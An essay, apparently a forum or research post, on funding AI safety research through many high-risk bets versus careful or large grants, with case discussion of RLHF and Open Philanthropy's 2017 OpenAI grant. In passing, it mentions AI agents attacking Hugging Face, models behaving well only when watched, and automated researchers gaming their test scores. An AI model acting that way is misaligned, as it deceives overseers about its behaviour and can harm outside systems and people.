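*High-risk high-reward philanthropy*, a forum post that argues for copying venture capital, compares giving to prospecting for gold. Most places have none, but one South African basin has produced over 30 per cent of all the gold ever mined, so a prospector should accept digging many empty holes. A reader objected that a prospector cannot find less than zero gold, but a grant can accidentally make an existential catastrophe more likely, for example by paying for a dangerous experiment, drawing attention to dangerous information or intensifying competition between AI companies.

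### Adding a negative tail

Take a bet that costs 1, has a 2 per cent chance of gaining 100 and otherwise gains nothing. Its net expected value is 0.02 × 100 − 1, or +1. Now add a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that loses 100:

0.02 × 100 − 0.01 × 100 − 1 = 0

The disaster is half as likely as the hit, but the stake has already used up half of the expected gain, so the disaster cancels the rest. The table shows what happens as the funder makes more of these bets.

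| Number of bets | Chance of at least one hit | Chance of at least one disaster (1% per bet) | Net value, no disasters possible | Net value, 1% chance of disaster | Net value, 1.5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.3% | 9.6% | +10 | 0 | −5 |
| 100 | 86.7% | 63.4% | +100 | 0 | −50 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | +1,000 | 0 | −500 |

Making more bets raises the chance of both hits and disasters and multiplies the average value of a bet, so a funder needs to know whether that average is above or below zero. Past results are a poor guide. If each bet has a 0.5 per cent chance of disaster, it is worth +0.5 on average, and the funder has a 61 per cent chance of making 100 bets without a disaster. If the chance of disaster is 1.5 per cent, each bet is worth −0.5 on average, but the funder still has a 22 per cent chance of making 100 bets without one. Most small samples contain no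 disaster, which makes a strategy look better than it is, just as most contain no giant success, which makes it look worse.

The balance is worse when only the first hit counts. Going from 100 bets to 200 raises the chance of at least one hit from 86.7 to 98.2 per cent, so the expected benefit rises by 11.5. At a 1 per cent chance of disaster per bet, the expected harm rises by 100, or by less if the disaster can also happen only once.

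### Why a funder may not see harm coming

A funder needs much the same knowledge to recognise a harmful project as to recognise a hit. Both require predicting what other people will do with the result and how it will work on a more capable system. A very high score may mean only that a project would have a large effect, good or bad.

Suppose 1,000 proposals include 20 hits and 10 disasters, and reviewers flag 80 per cent of the hits but can't tell disasters from hits. They will flag 16 hits and 8 disasters, the same two-to-one ratio as in the full set. Rejecting most of the duds would save the funder a lot of money, but it wouldn't improve the odds that an influential project is a good one.

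Looking for neglected ideas is also dangerous because, as Karnofsky warned in his 2016 essay, a funder with a superficial understanding may be drawn to exciting projects that others turned down for good reasons. If ten funders consider the same harmful project, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of mistaking it for a good one, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will fund it. Philosophers call this the *unilateralist's curse*. A funder who makes this mistake may take the others' refusals as a sign that the idea is neglected.

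### Speeding up AI

Alignment research can speed up AI development, because a model that does what people ask is a better product. The best-known dispute is about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers people prefer, using a second model that learns to predict those preferences. Paul Christiano was the first author of the 2017 paper that prototyped the method. According to *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF*, he saw it as a "basic solution" that would make it easier to work on harder alignment problems. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT.

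In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) between 2017 and 2020 against the charge that it did more harm than good. A critic commenting on the post said RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3. The critic also estimated that ChatGPT, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation, had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra research investment would have.

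Christiano thought ChatGPT had succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought they would have noticed sooner or later anyway, and that OpenAI could have achieved nearly the same effect by training the model on examples of good conversations. The critic replied that producing those examples would have been much more laborious and would have given OpenAI less control, particularly over controversial remarks, the biggest problem with earlier chatbots.

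They disagreed less about the size of the effect. Christiano was probably willing to accept the $10 billion figure as a 2 to 5 per cent increase on a total of $200 billion to $500 billion. He guessed that an increase of that size could bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, and that AGI would arrive one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. He attributed only part of that difference to RLHF.

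The harm from losing a few weeks depends on how people would have used them. If a year of extra preparation lowers the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, losing four weeks raises it by about 0.15 points, and RLHF was worth developing if it lowered the risk by more than that. If ChatGPT brought AGI forward by a year, RLHF would need to have lowered the risk by more than 2 points. Nobody can measure these quantities, but Christiano's estimate would have to be too low by a factor of ten or more for the added risk to be that large.

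Some defenders add that companies would have developed RLHF anyway. This reduces the harm, but it reduces the benefit for the same reason.

### False assurance

A method that doesn't work can do more harm than no method if a developer relies on it. Suppose a developer has a system with a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and would normally hold it back until the chance fell to 2 per cent. Because of an unsound method, the developer believes the chance is already 1 per cent and releases the system. The research has added 8 percentage points of risk compared with waiting. If nobody had believed the result, only the grant would have been wasted.

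The danger is therefore greatest for failed bets that look like hits. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* considers plain RLHF, as used in ChatGPT, insufficient for alignment, but distinguishes this from using RLHF as one component of a larger plan. It suggests that some of ChatGPT's ordinary failures come from limited ability and may disappear as models grow. A developer could easily mistake that improvement for progress on alignment, especially since it has a commercial reason to believe its product is ready.

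Critics can limit this harm by publishing a method's defects, as the DeepMind team did with sparse autoencoders. Funders could pay for such criticism, but a funder who has just announced a success has little incentive to.

### Using up people and attention

A failed bet can cost more than the money put in, because a researcher who spends two years on a poor project could have spent them on a good one. When an engineer leaves a strong start-up for a weak one, the weak company's investor doesn't count the loss to the strong one, but a philanthropist who cares about the whole field should count losses to other projects. If a funder spends $200,000 to hire someone who would otherwise have done alignment work worth $1 million, and the project fails completely, the loss is far more than $200,000. The loss is smaller if the person would otherwise have worked on something unrelated, and there may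 be a gain if they would have been making AI systems more powerful.

A grant can also bring someone into alignment research who later moves to work that makes models more capable. Safety and capabilities work are often hard to tell apart, and commercial work has much more money behind it. A researcher who drifts into commercial work may still believe it is alignment research.

Weak work takes up readers' time too. If a field has 20 papers and one is excellent, a reader who chooses ten at random has a 50 per cent chance of finding it. If funders pay for 80 more weak papers, the chance falls to 10 per cent, though none of those 80 grants looks harmful on its own. Readers reduce the problem by relying on recommendations, but these are less reliable in conceptual research. This is a milder version of the harm that Yudkowsky expects from a flood of money.

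### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

The most disputed bet in the field is a $30 million grant that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, made to OpenAI in 2017. Under the terms in Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017), OpenAI, then a non-profit less than two years old, would receive $10 million a year for three years. Karnofsky would join its board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance.

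Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the money. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind best combined leading researchers with an explicit aim of building transformative AI. It also thought that if such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI was fairly likely to influence events far more than any group that worked only on reducing risk. Open Philanthropy found planning more than ten years ahead very hard, and thought close involvement would prepare it for more situations than funding any particular line of research. It was willing to pay a lot for a small chance of a very large impact.

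In its published reasons, Open Philanthropy said that general support would probably be beneficial in itself, and didn't weigh the possibility that the support might speed up a dangerous race. It did disclose that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Christiano, were advising it and living in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

Hoffman (2017) calculated in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than all of its other AI safety grants combined. He thought OpenAI was mainly getting an endorsement, because accepting the board seat made Open Philanthropy a public supporter of the project.

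OpenAI still listed Karnofsky as a director in 2018. It set up a for-profit arm in 2019. Karnofsky later left the board because his wife, Daniela Amodei, had co-founded Anthropic, a competitor. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, was on the board when it fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. According to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, the company's charter gave Toner the power to halt its attempt to build AGI. Altman returned within days, and Toner left the board.

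Critics take this as evidence that the influence was worth little when it mattered. They also argue that the grant made OpenAI look more concerned with safety than it was and encouraged people to work there. OpenAI spent about $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, a quarter of its expenses, so $10 million was nearly a third of that year's total.

Defenders of the grant reply that OpenAI would have existed without it. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a participant who had looked through communications from 2016 and spoken to Karnofsky thought this was effectively certain. The participant thought OpenAI would probably have sought investors and created its for-profit arm sooner, or its original donors would have given more.

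Another participant thought the money could still have mattered, and compared research to drawing balls from an urn. Each draw costs $1 million and has perhaps a 1 per cent chance of producing a model impressive enough to attract large investors. The grant paid for 30 draws. If OpenAI had no other money, the grant raised its chance of success from zero to 26 per cent. If it could already afford 100 draws, the chance rose from 63 to 73 per cent, and if it could afford 1,000, the chance hardly changed. OpenAI's founding donors had promised up to $1 billion, though it is unclear how much of that OpenAI could have used. A former director of Vicarious, another AI laboratory, objected that investors don't wait for one dramatic success, and said they had funded Vicarious because of its story and smaller milestones.

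The benefits are just as hard to determine. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to alignment research over four years. One commenter took this as proof that the grant had been worthwhile, but another pointed out that 20 per cent of the 2023 total would be a tiny fraction of what OpenAI had by 2027. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for the research in 2024.

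Before Altman's dismissal, Karnofsky said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he didn't count the grant among Open Philanthropy's worse ones. He accepted that faster AI progress leaves less time to prepare, but he thought OpenAI took the risks more seriously than the company that would probably have existed in its place. In May 2026, a commenter on a post by a Coefficient grantmaker called the grant "fairly terrible" in hindsight and asked for a public account of what went wrong.

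People can agree on these events and still disagree about whether the grant did more good than harm, because small differences in their estimates can change the answer. One defender imagined that it had made the AI race 0.001 per cent faster and OpenAI 5 per cent more focused on alignment, and thought that an excellent trade. A critic thought a speed-up of 0.1 per cent would probably outweigh the same gain in focus, but was unsure. Over ten years, the defender's speed-up amounts to about 53 minutes and the critic's to about three and a half days. Board meetings are private, so outsiders can't check what Karnofsky changed.

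The stakes are also much larger than the grant. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) describes the foundation as the largest non-profit in the United States and reports doubts about its independence from the company. If the grant were responsible for a thousandth of the foundation's $130 billion in assets, that share would be $130 million, more than four times the grant. The harm or good that OpenAI's technology does could be far greater.

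### How careful should a funder be?

Most small research grants can do little harm. Paying a theorist $100,000 to work on a definition of agency is very unlikely to speed up an industry that spends hundreds of billions. The OpenAI grant was 150 times as large as a $200,000 grant, supported a laboratory that was building more powerful AI, and came with a public endorsement, so it is weak evidence against giving small sums to people with unusual framings.

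A project with a small budget can still have a large effect. RLHF began as research by a few people, and once they published it, any company could use it. Easy copying makes a good alignment method very valuable, but it spreads harmful ideas just as well. A project's subject is therefore a better guide to its dangers than its budget.

Refusing to fund projects also has a downside. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, May 2026) explains that when Coefficient hires one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars usually sit in an account for another year. A new recruit would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. One commenter noted that more grantmakers could also help avoid funding harmful projects. A funder who rejects everything that might conceivably go wrong will also reject some hits, and is unlikely to find out which ones.

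Under Karnofsky's rule, the funder estimates how much good a project would do in the best plausible case, where it fully achieves its goals, and how much damage it could do in the worst, where it is misguided. The worst case determines how cautiously to proceed and how hard to look for counterarguments before paying, but it doesn't automatically rule the project out. Karnofsky said on the podcast that he would investigate the downsides of a large decision until further work added little, then go ahead if he still expected more good than harm.

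This can help a great deal if the danger is concentrated in a few projects. Suppose that, in a set of 100 bets, ten each have a 10 per cent chance of disaster and the rest have none. The average chance is still 1 per cent, so with the payoffs used earlier the whole set has an expected value of zero. Dropping the ten leaves ninety bets with a combined expected value of +90. The funder only has to recognise which projects could do great damage, which is easier than predicting which ones will.

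The rule is harder to apply when the same feature makes a project both promising and dangerous. Open Philanthropy valued its influence over OpenAI because OpenAI might become one of the most powerful developers of AI. The worst plausible case was that this would happen and Open Philanthropy would lose that influence. A funder who had planned for that case might have pressed for safeguards that would outlast Karnofsky's time on the board.

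## How can a funder run this model when judgement is scarce?

A funder who makes many small bets needs grantmakers with time to assess each one. They have to read the proposal, find out about the people behind it, consider what could go wrong and, if the money comes in stages, review the project a year later. In 2026, funding for AI safety was growing faster than the number of people who could do this work.

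### How many small grants can one person make?

Hazell estimated in March 2026 that 30 to 60 people worldwide worked full-time on investigating and recommending AI safety grants, though he spent about 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. Coefficient Giving alone expected to move about $1 billion in AI grants that year. That is $17 million to $33 million per person, or 83 to 167 grants of $200,000. The figures would be higher if they included money from the other funders that employ some of these people.

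Hazell guessed that he spent a third of his time at Coefficient on other things, such as advising grantees, hiring and writing memos. If a working year has 1,800 hours, that leaves 1,200 for grants, or 7 to 14 hours for each $200,000 grant. Those hours also have to cover the proposals the funder rejects. If it accepts one in ten, each proposal gets between about 45 and 85 minutes. Someone who gave away the same total in $5 million grants would make three to seven a year and could spend 180 to 360 hours on each. A funder short of grantmakers will therefore tend to make large grants, whether or not they work better.

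The field may also have too few people to receive the money. Spending $1 billion a year in $200,000 grants would take 5,000 grants. Marcus Abramovitch, commenting on a post by Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient, extrapolated from older counts to about 1,400 people working full-time on AI safety. A Coefficient grantmaker thought that was too low, but even twice as many would be far fewer than 5,000.

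### More grantmakers or a lower bar?

Muehlhauser wants more grantmakers. His team answers applications, renews past grants, and looks for founders to start projects that nobody is running. It has shifted towards looking for founders because funders don't receive promising applications for most of the activities they would like to support (*Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, lukeprog, 2025). This work takes far more staff time per dollar, so the team closed an open call for proposals to free up time.

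Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, saw no reason for good organisations to wait for money. He named five that could absorb another $10 million, including MATS and METR, which tests what AI models can do. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, where he has sometimes worked, hires people for a month or two to investigate organisations and move millions of dollars to them. Alexander argued that if this works, Coefficient could do it too, and if it doesn't, the fund is doing harm and should stop.

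Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation can have a funding gap because it wants donors other than Coefficient, or because its next project is worthwhile but weaker than Coefficient's other options. Coefficient may also have funded it recently or not yet reached it in the queue. He knew things about some of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grantees that made him doubt them, and wondered whether grantmakers with more time would have made the same choices. Another commenter suggested that Coefficient share such information with the fund, which would cost much less than hiring people to find it again.

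Abramovitch doubted that there was a shortage of grantmakers. The field has 1,400 people and about 50 grantmakers, which is 28 people per grantmaker, or about three organisations of ten. Many of the 28 work for companies or governments and need no grants. The Coefficient grantmaker answered that the comparison should count the people who could be doing AI safety work if somebody funded them. Abramovitch was not convinced, and said that if good projects are scarcer than money, some grantmakers should leave and run projects themselves.

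A commenter called Buhl asked why Coefficient didn't investigate grants less thoroughly instead of hiring. Hazell replied that, as far as he could tell, grantmakers were already less rigorous than a year before.

The earlier example of strong and weak reviewers can help show the benefit of Buhl's suggestion. In that example, one proposal in 100 is a hit. Strong reviewers flag 80 per cent of the hits and 5 per cent of the rest, while weak reviewers flag 30 per cent of the hits and 20 per cent of the rest. Suppose the same grantmaker can be a strong reviewer by spending 20 hours on each proposal, or a weak one by spending two.

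| In 1,200 hours | Thorough review | Quick review |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals reviewed | 60 | 600 |
| Hits among them | 0.6 | 6 |
| Hits funded | 0.48 | 1.8 |
| Grants of $200,000 made | 3.5 | 121 |
| Money spent | $0.7 million | $24 million |

With quick review, a funder pays almost ten times as much for each hit but finds nearly four times as many, and $24 million is about what each grantmaker has to place anyway. Buhl's case is good when money is plentiful and time is short. But quick reviewers will catch fewer of the harmful projects, and the calculation assumes there are 600 proposals as good as the first 60.

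The evidence on the second point is mixed. Peter Favaloro, a grantmaker in technical AI safety at what was then Open Philanthropy, acknowledged that a lack of staff had held back his grants. But when his team looked for what it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start. Hazell, who worked on AI governance, regularly saw plausibly good proposals rejected or left in the queue because there weren't enough staff. The two may have been describing different areas. In September 2026 Alexander told readers of Astral Codex Ten that billionaires had "most of the obvious things covered". If that is true, somebody has to notice or create the remaining opportunities, and quick review won't find many of them.

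### What do the share listings change?

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reported that its seven co-founders had promised to give away 80 per cent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price. Anthropic also plans to put 5 per cent of its shares into a public benefit fund and matches employees' gifts of shares. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

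Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) that donors enriched by listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would give about $40 billion a year if they spent a tenth of their assets annually. That is four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Much of the money will go to causes such as global health and animal welfare, but if just 5 per cent went to AI safety, it would add $2 billion a year to the $1 billion from Coefficient. The same 30 to 60 grantmakers would then each have to place $50 million to $100 million a year, and the field would need about 90 of them to get back to $33 million each.

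The $40 billion assumed that both companies would list in 2026. OpenAI has postponed its listing to the first half of 2027 and cut the valuation it is seeking from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price, then rose to 45 per cent above it, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) reported in December. At the higher price, the co-founders' pledge would be worth about $162 billion. A funder who promises a second grant in two years should sell enough shares now to cover it, because the price may have halved by then.

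Stan (2026) pointed out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on how much those companies are worth. In November 2025 Coefficient gave $36 million to Redwood Research, a safety non-profit that later helped OpenAI analyse its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Berger told Smith that Coefficient was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", but its main donors were early investors in Anthropic. According to Pollard, they moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. Donors whose money comes from a company's shares may still be poor judges of research suggesting that the company's methods don't work.

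### Ways to make judgement go further

Funders can get more out of each hour of a grantmaker's time in several ways, which differ in what the funder has to recognise and when.

| Method | What the funder has to recognise | When |
|---|---|---|
| Staged funding | Early results that deserve more money | After each stage |
| Regranting | People with good judgement | Before they make any grants |
| Lottery above a bar | Proposals with no chance, or too much danger | Before the draw |
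| Prize | An entry that meets a published test | After the work |
| Payment after results | The value of finished work | Possibly years later |
| Shares in a company | A business that will make AI safer by growing | Before investing |
| One large grant | A team that can use the money well | Before most of the work |

### Paying in stages

Project Tailwind, Coefficient Giving's call for founders, is the field's closest copy of venture capital. Its grants come in stages, according to Coefficient's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A pre-seed grant of up to $2 million lasts 9 to 18 months and pays founders to develop an idea, build a team and test their approach. A seed grant of up to $20 million lasts 18 to 36 months and pays for launching and expanding an organisation. For grants above $20 million, Coefficient wants an outstanding founding team or an organisation with a strong record, and a meaningful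 likelihood of success. Grantees can apply for the next grant before the current one runs out, and for seed money after three months if the work is going well.

The first decision depends mostly on the founders. Applicants describe their record, abilities and plans, and the strongest may go straight to a short pitch meeting, after which Coefficient aims to decide quickly. It wants ambitious people who move fast and can build teams, particularly strong engineers, machine-learning researchers, auditors and people who have started organisations before. It publishes a list of projects it would like to fund but accepts other ideas. Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind* adds that the funder is recruiting talent scouts and paying a bounty for referrals of successful founders, so other people do part of the searching.

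At the second stage, Coefficient has to judge what the founders did with the money. It warns them that a non-profit can't use rising revenue as evidence that its work is succeeding, and that even a company's revenue may not track the impact that matters. After three months, a team that builds a tool for auditing models could point to an AI company that uses it, but a theorist might have no comparable evidence after 18 months.

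Tailwind is also less of a many-bets programme than it looks. A grantmaker with $30 million might make ten pre-seed grants of $1 million and one seed grant of $20 million. If one idea in 50 is sound, the chance that the ten include a sound one is only 18 per cent, and the funder cannot pick out a sound idea at a later review if it never funded one. Making 150 first grants of $200,000 would raise the chance to 95 per cent but use up the whole $30 million, leaving nothing to develop the sound ideas. A funder who limits staged funding to a few well-staffed teams relies mainly on choosing good founders, as Karnofsky advised, and uses the search theory behind staged development only as a second safeguard.

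Funders can also build the stages into a single grant. Hazell says a grantmaker may make the second half of a grant conditional on certain milestones. This saves a second application, but the funder has to write the milestones at the start, when it knows least. "Hire two engineers by June" is easy to check but gives little evidence about whether the idea is right. "Show that the method detects deception" is closer to what the funder wants, but a researcher who discovers that deception was the wrong thing to look for will miss the milestone after doing useful work. For research with an unusual framing, a funder might instead ask for a written account of what the researcher now believes and what evidence would change their mind, though someone then has to judge whether the account is any good.

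### Giving the decision to other people

A *regrantor* receives a budget from a funder and decides alone which projects to support. Manifund runs a regranting programme for AI safety. Suppose a funder spends 40 hours choosing each of 20 regrantors, and each regrantor makes ten grants of $200,000. The funder has then spent 800 hours on 200 grants worth $40 million, or four hours per grant. The regrantors may spend another ten hours on each grant, but they are researchers and founders who are not among the 30 to 60 full-time grantmakers, and they may already know the applicants. At that rate, each regrantor gives up 100 hours of their own work.

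Regranting works only if the funder can recognise good judgement in others, and a regrantor's record won't help much at first. Suppose an ordinary regrantor's grants each have a 2 per cent chance of a hit and an excellent one's have a 5 per cent chance. After ten grants, the ordinary regrantor has an 18 per cent chance of at least one hit and the excellent one a 40 per cent chance, so most excellent regrantors will have no hits. It may be easier to choose regrantors who disagree about what the alignment problem is. Their grants would rest on a wider range of assumptions, whereas 20 friends from the same office would tend to fund the same ideas and might fund one another's projects.

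The Survival and Flourishing Fund has a more elaborate system, called the S-Process. Oliver Habryka of LessWrong, who helped build it, described it to Austin Chen of Manifund in 2026. Several recommenders read the applications, and each specifies where they would put the first $10,000, the next $10,000, and so on over a wide range of budgets. Donors then decide how much money to entrust to each recommender, and software shows which grants would result.

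Suppose recommenders A and B both rank project X first, and X needs $200,000. A's second choice is Y and B's is Z. A donor entrusts $250,000 to each, and the software processes A's choices first. A's money pays for X in full and gives Y the remaining $50,000, so all of B's $250,000 goes to Z. A might be tempted to rank X low so that B pays for it and all of A's money goes to Y. Habryka therefore thinks it is important that the donor decides last. Donors can read the recommenders' reasoning, look for this kind of gaming, and give less than planned or nothing.

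The donor only has to judge how well other people reason about projects, not the projects themselves. Recommenders need not be individual people. According to Habryka, every round has included an AI recommender and an artificial recommender that averages everyone's preferences.

The system takes a lot of time. The fund wants every recommender to read every application. Habryka considers this absurd, since few people can judge both an interpretability project and a biodefence project. If 300 people apply and each application takes 15 minutes to read, ten recommenders spend 750 hours reading. Sending each application to only the three best-qualified recommenders would reduce that to 225 hours. Chen, who has applied on Manifund's behalf, called the application the most complicated he had seen.

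The fund holds only one round a year, so it lets "speculation grantors" make quicker grants in the meantime and evaluates their choices afterwards. In 2026 it stopped these quick grants to advocacy organisations, which Habryka thought had delayed between $3 million and $10 million for about 25 groups that had been expecting the money. He was planning a rival platform with quarterly rounds, starting with about $10 million, so he had an interest in pointing out the fund's faults. He also argues that full-time grantmaking makes people worse at the job, because they stop doing the kind of work they are judging. If he is right, the way to address the shortage is to use more part-time grantmakers.

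A funder can also delegate to whole funds. Coefficient Giving applies this idea to global health in its *Request for Proposals* for "Launchpad Funds". It offers new funds $200,000 to $10 million over up to two years, then $10 million to more than $50 million over up to three, and considers whether a fund could attract $100 million or more from other donors. It expects to make at least ten first-stage grants and three larger ones. A funder could set up a similar scheme in alignment, but alignment funds would lack a measure of success as direct as the number of illnesses prevented, which a global health fund can count before it asks for the second payment.

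### Drawing lots above a bar

In a lottery, reviewers only have to reject proposals that have no chance or could do serious damage. Spending 15 minutes on each of the 600 proposals in the earlier example would take 150 hours, instead of the 1,200 needed for quick review. If these checks reject two thirds of the proposals but none of the six hits, drawing 120 grants at random from the remaining 200 funds 3.6 hits on average, twice as many as quick review. Even if the checks wrongly reject half of the hits, the lottery funds 1.8 on average, the same as quick review in an eighth of the time.

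The result depends on the bar, and what a 15-minute check should cover is hard to decide in this field. Rejecting applicants without publications or a well-known supervisor would be fast, but it would exclude many of the people that advocates of unusual framings want to reach. Shimi's test of whether the researcher understands the basic difficulties of alignment suits the purpose better, but it needs a reviewer who understands them too.

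A funder with plenty of money but few grantmakers may not need the draw, since the simple bar is what saves time and the draw only limits spending. Funding all 200 proposals above the bar would cost $40 million and include every hit that survived the check. For such a funder, the draw would be worth keeping only as an experiment. With or without the draw, grants that are easy to get attract applications, and a second round might bring 3,000 proposals with the same six hits.

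### Prizes and payment after results

A prize lets the funder postpone judgement until the work is finished. The Ansari X Prize offered $10 million to the first private team to fly a craft with room for three people to space twice within two weeks. Twenty-six teams entered and together spent over $100 million, and one won in 2004. Anyone could check whether a craft had reached space and come back, so the organisers did not need to know which designs or engineers were best.

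An alignment prize needs a clear test. In the contests held so far, either the organisers judged entries by argument or the test didn't fully measure what they cared about. Finding planted faults would suit a prize, since the funder would know the right answers. But a funder could hardly write the rules of a prize for the best new way to state the alignment problem. Entrants also have to pay for their own attempts, which favours people with savings or an employer.

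A funder who can't write the rules in advance can pay afterwards for work that turned out to be valuable. The researcher still needs money at the start, so an investor could supply it in return for a tradable share of any later payment, called an *impact certificate*. Chen has said that his ideal system would look something like this, or like venture capital, with donors periodically rewarding the funds whose projects had done well.

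The payments have to be large. If a project costs $200,000 and has a 2 per cent chance of a hit, the investor breaks even only if a hit pays $10 million. If the funder takes four years to recognise a hit, and investors want a 10 per cent annual return, the payment has to rise to $14.6 million. If the funder also recognises only half of the hits, it has to rise to about $29 million. If the funder sometimes pays for work that only looks valuable, investors will learn to back such work. Investors also have to believe that the funder will still have the money, and still value the same things, several years later.

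Paying later helps in one respect, because the funder can judge finished work instead of a proposal and, after a few years, see who has built on it.

### Buying shares in safety companies

A funder can also invest in companies that sell safety tools or services, such as Goodfire, which works on interpretability. Coefficient is open to for-profit founders if their work has a clear charitable purpose. It expects them to set up a public benefit corporation, whose charter commits it to a public benefit alongside profit. It offers to refer other founders to investors who care about safety.

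A funder can stretch its budget by investing in companies. If it expects to get back 70 cents of each dollar it invests, $1 million in shares has an expected net cost of $300,000, so to match a grant, the company needs to do only 30 per cent as much good per dollar invested. As with other start-ups, returns vary widely around the average, and the money may take ten years to come back.

Chen likes companies because customers tell them whether they are producing anything of value, while a research non-profit can go on for years without finding out. But customers can only judge what they can see. A company might sell one product that stops AI systems from leaking a bank's private data, and another that checks whether a model behaves well only when it thinks someone is watching. Banks will pay for the first because they know what a leak costs. Few will pay for the second, because nobody has yet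 lost money to a model that was pretending to behave well. The company will move its engineers to the product that sells, and its shares will rise. An investor who took the share price as evidence of progress on alignment would be badly misled.

Donors can sometimes create demand for a product that no customer would otherwise pay for. In 2007, five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion to top up the price of pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries, provided that manufacturers met standards set in advance. Donors could similarly promise to pay AI companies to buy the unprofitable safety check, but they would again need a written standard that a useless product could not meet.

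### One large grant

Resolution, which is funded through one large bet instead of many small ones, has announced a $160 million grant, $52 million of it conditional. The conditional part is larger than the total funding of the British Alignment Project, which supports 60 teams.

Splitting $160 million into grants of $200,000 would mean making 800 grants, enough to occupy one grantmaker for five to ten years. Suppose the decision to make a single $160 million grant took 400 hours. At ten hours per small grant, the grantmaker could have used that time to make 40 small grants worth $8 million in total. If each had a 2 per cent chance of being a hit, they would produce 0.8 hits on average. If the other $152 million would otherwise have stayed in the bank, the large grant needs to do better than 0.8 hits. If other people could have placed that money in equally good small grants, it needs to do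 better than 16, the average from all 800.

The case for a bet of this size depends partly on the shortage of grantmakers, so it weakens if regranting or a simple funding bar can get around that shortage. The funder can also keep unspent money for next year, when there may be better ideas to fund, but a funder who expects dangerous systems soon has fewer years in which to spend it.

A large organisation can make small bets of its own. Its research director sees the work every week and can move people from a failing project to a promising one without applying for a grant. This delegates the decisions to one person who has a great deal of information but a single view of the problem. If that view is wrong, most of the projects fail together. The studies of Canadian researchers also found diminishing returns at sums hundreds of times smaller, although they did not cover teams that need large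 amounts of computing power.

Holding back $52 million, about a third, preserves some of the advantage of staging, but only if the funder would really withhold the money. By the time the funder has to decide, the organisation may have hired people it would have to dismiss without the payment. Conditions about hiring or spending are easy to enforce, but meeting them proves little. A condition about progress on alignment would need a judge whom both sides trusted.

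### Can automation make the bets cheaper?

Much of a small research grant pays for someone's time. If AI agents could do the work, a funder might test a thousand ideas for what it now costs to test ten.

Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (August 2026) studied automated researchers that tried to mitigate ten alignment failures. Known failures suit automation because someone can measure how often a model misbehaves before and after a change. An agent can try a change, measure the result and try again hundreds of times without anyone judging each change. People still have to check that the best-scoring change removed the fault rather than merely teaching the model to avoid the test.

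Research without such a number has gone less well. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering and ran the experiments themselves, but the original authors, who knew the questions best, rejected both resulting papers. Two papers are a small sample, authors may judge a rival answer to their own question harshly, and models have improved since.

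The score matters more than the number of attempts. Suppose, for example, that two ideas in 100 are sound, and an automated test passes both of them and 5 per cent of the others.

| Ideas tested | Sound ideas passed | Unsound ideas passed | Time for people to check all passes, at 20 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | about 5 | 138 hours |
| 10,000 | 200 | 490 | 13,800 hours |

Testing a hundred times as many ideas yields a hundred times as many sound ones, but 71 per cent of the ideas that pass are still unsound, and checking every pass would take one grantmaker more than eleven years at 1,200 hours a year. If the test passed only one unsound idea in 1,000, the 10,000 ideas would yield 200 sound ones and about 10 unsound ones, and a funder could accept the results with almost no checking. If it passed sound and unsound ideas equally often, only one pass in 50 would be sound, however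 many ideas the agents tried.

Real agents make the problem worse by optimising for the score. An agent that tries 500 versions of a method and reports the best is selecting for errors in the test as well as for improvements in the method. AI also makes submissions easier to write, which leaves funders with more to review. Tailwind automatically filters out submissions that its systems identify as AI-generated.

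Automation could therefore let funders make many more bets on making models less flattering, or on finding planted faults, well before it does the same for new framings. A funder who wants more bets of both kinds could start by paying people to design tests that are hard to fool. For some framings, working out what such a test would measure is most of the research.
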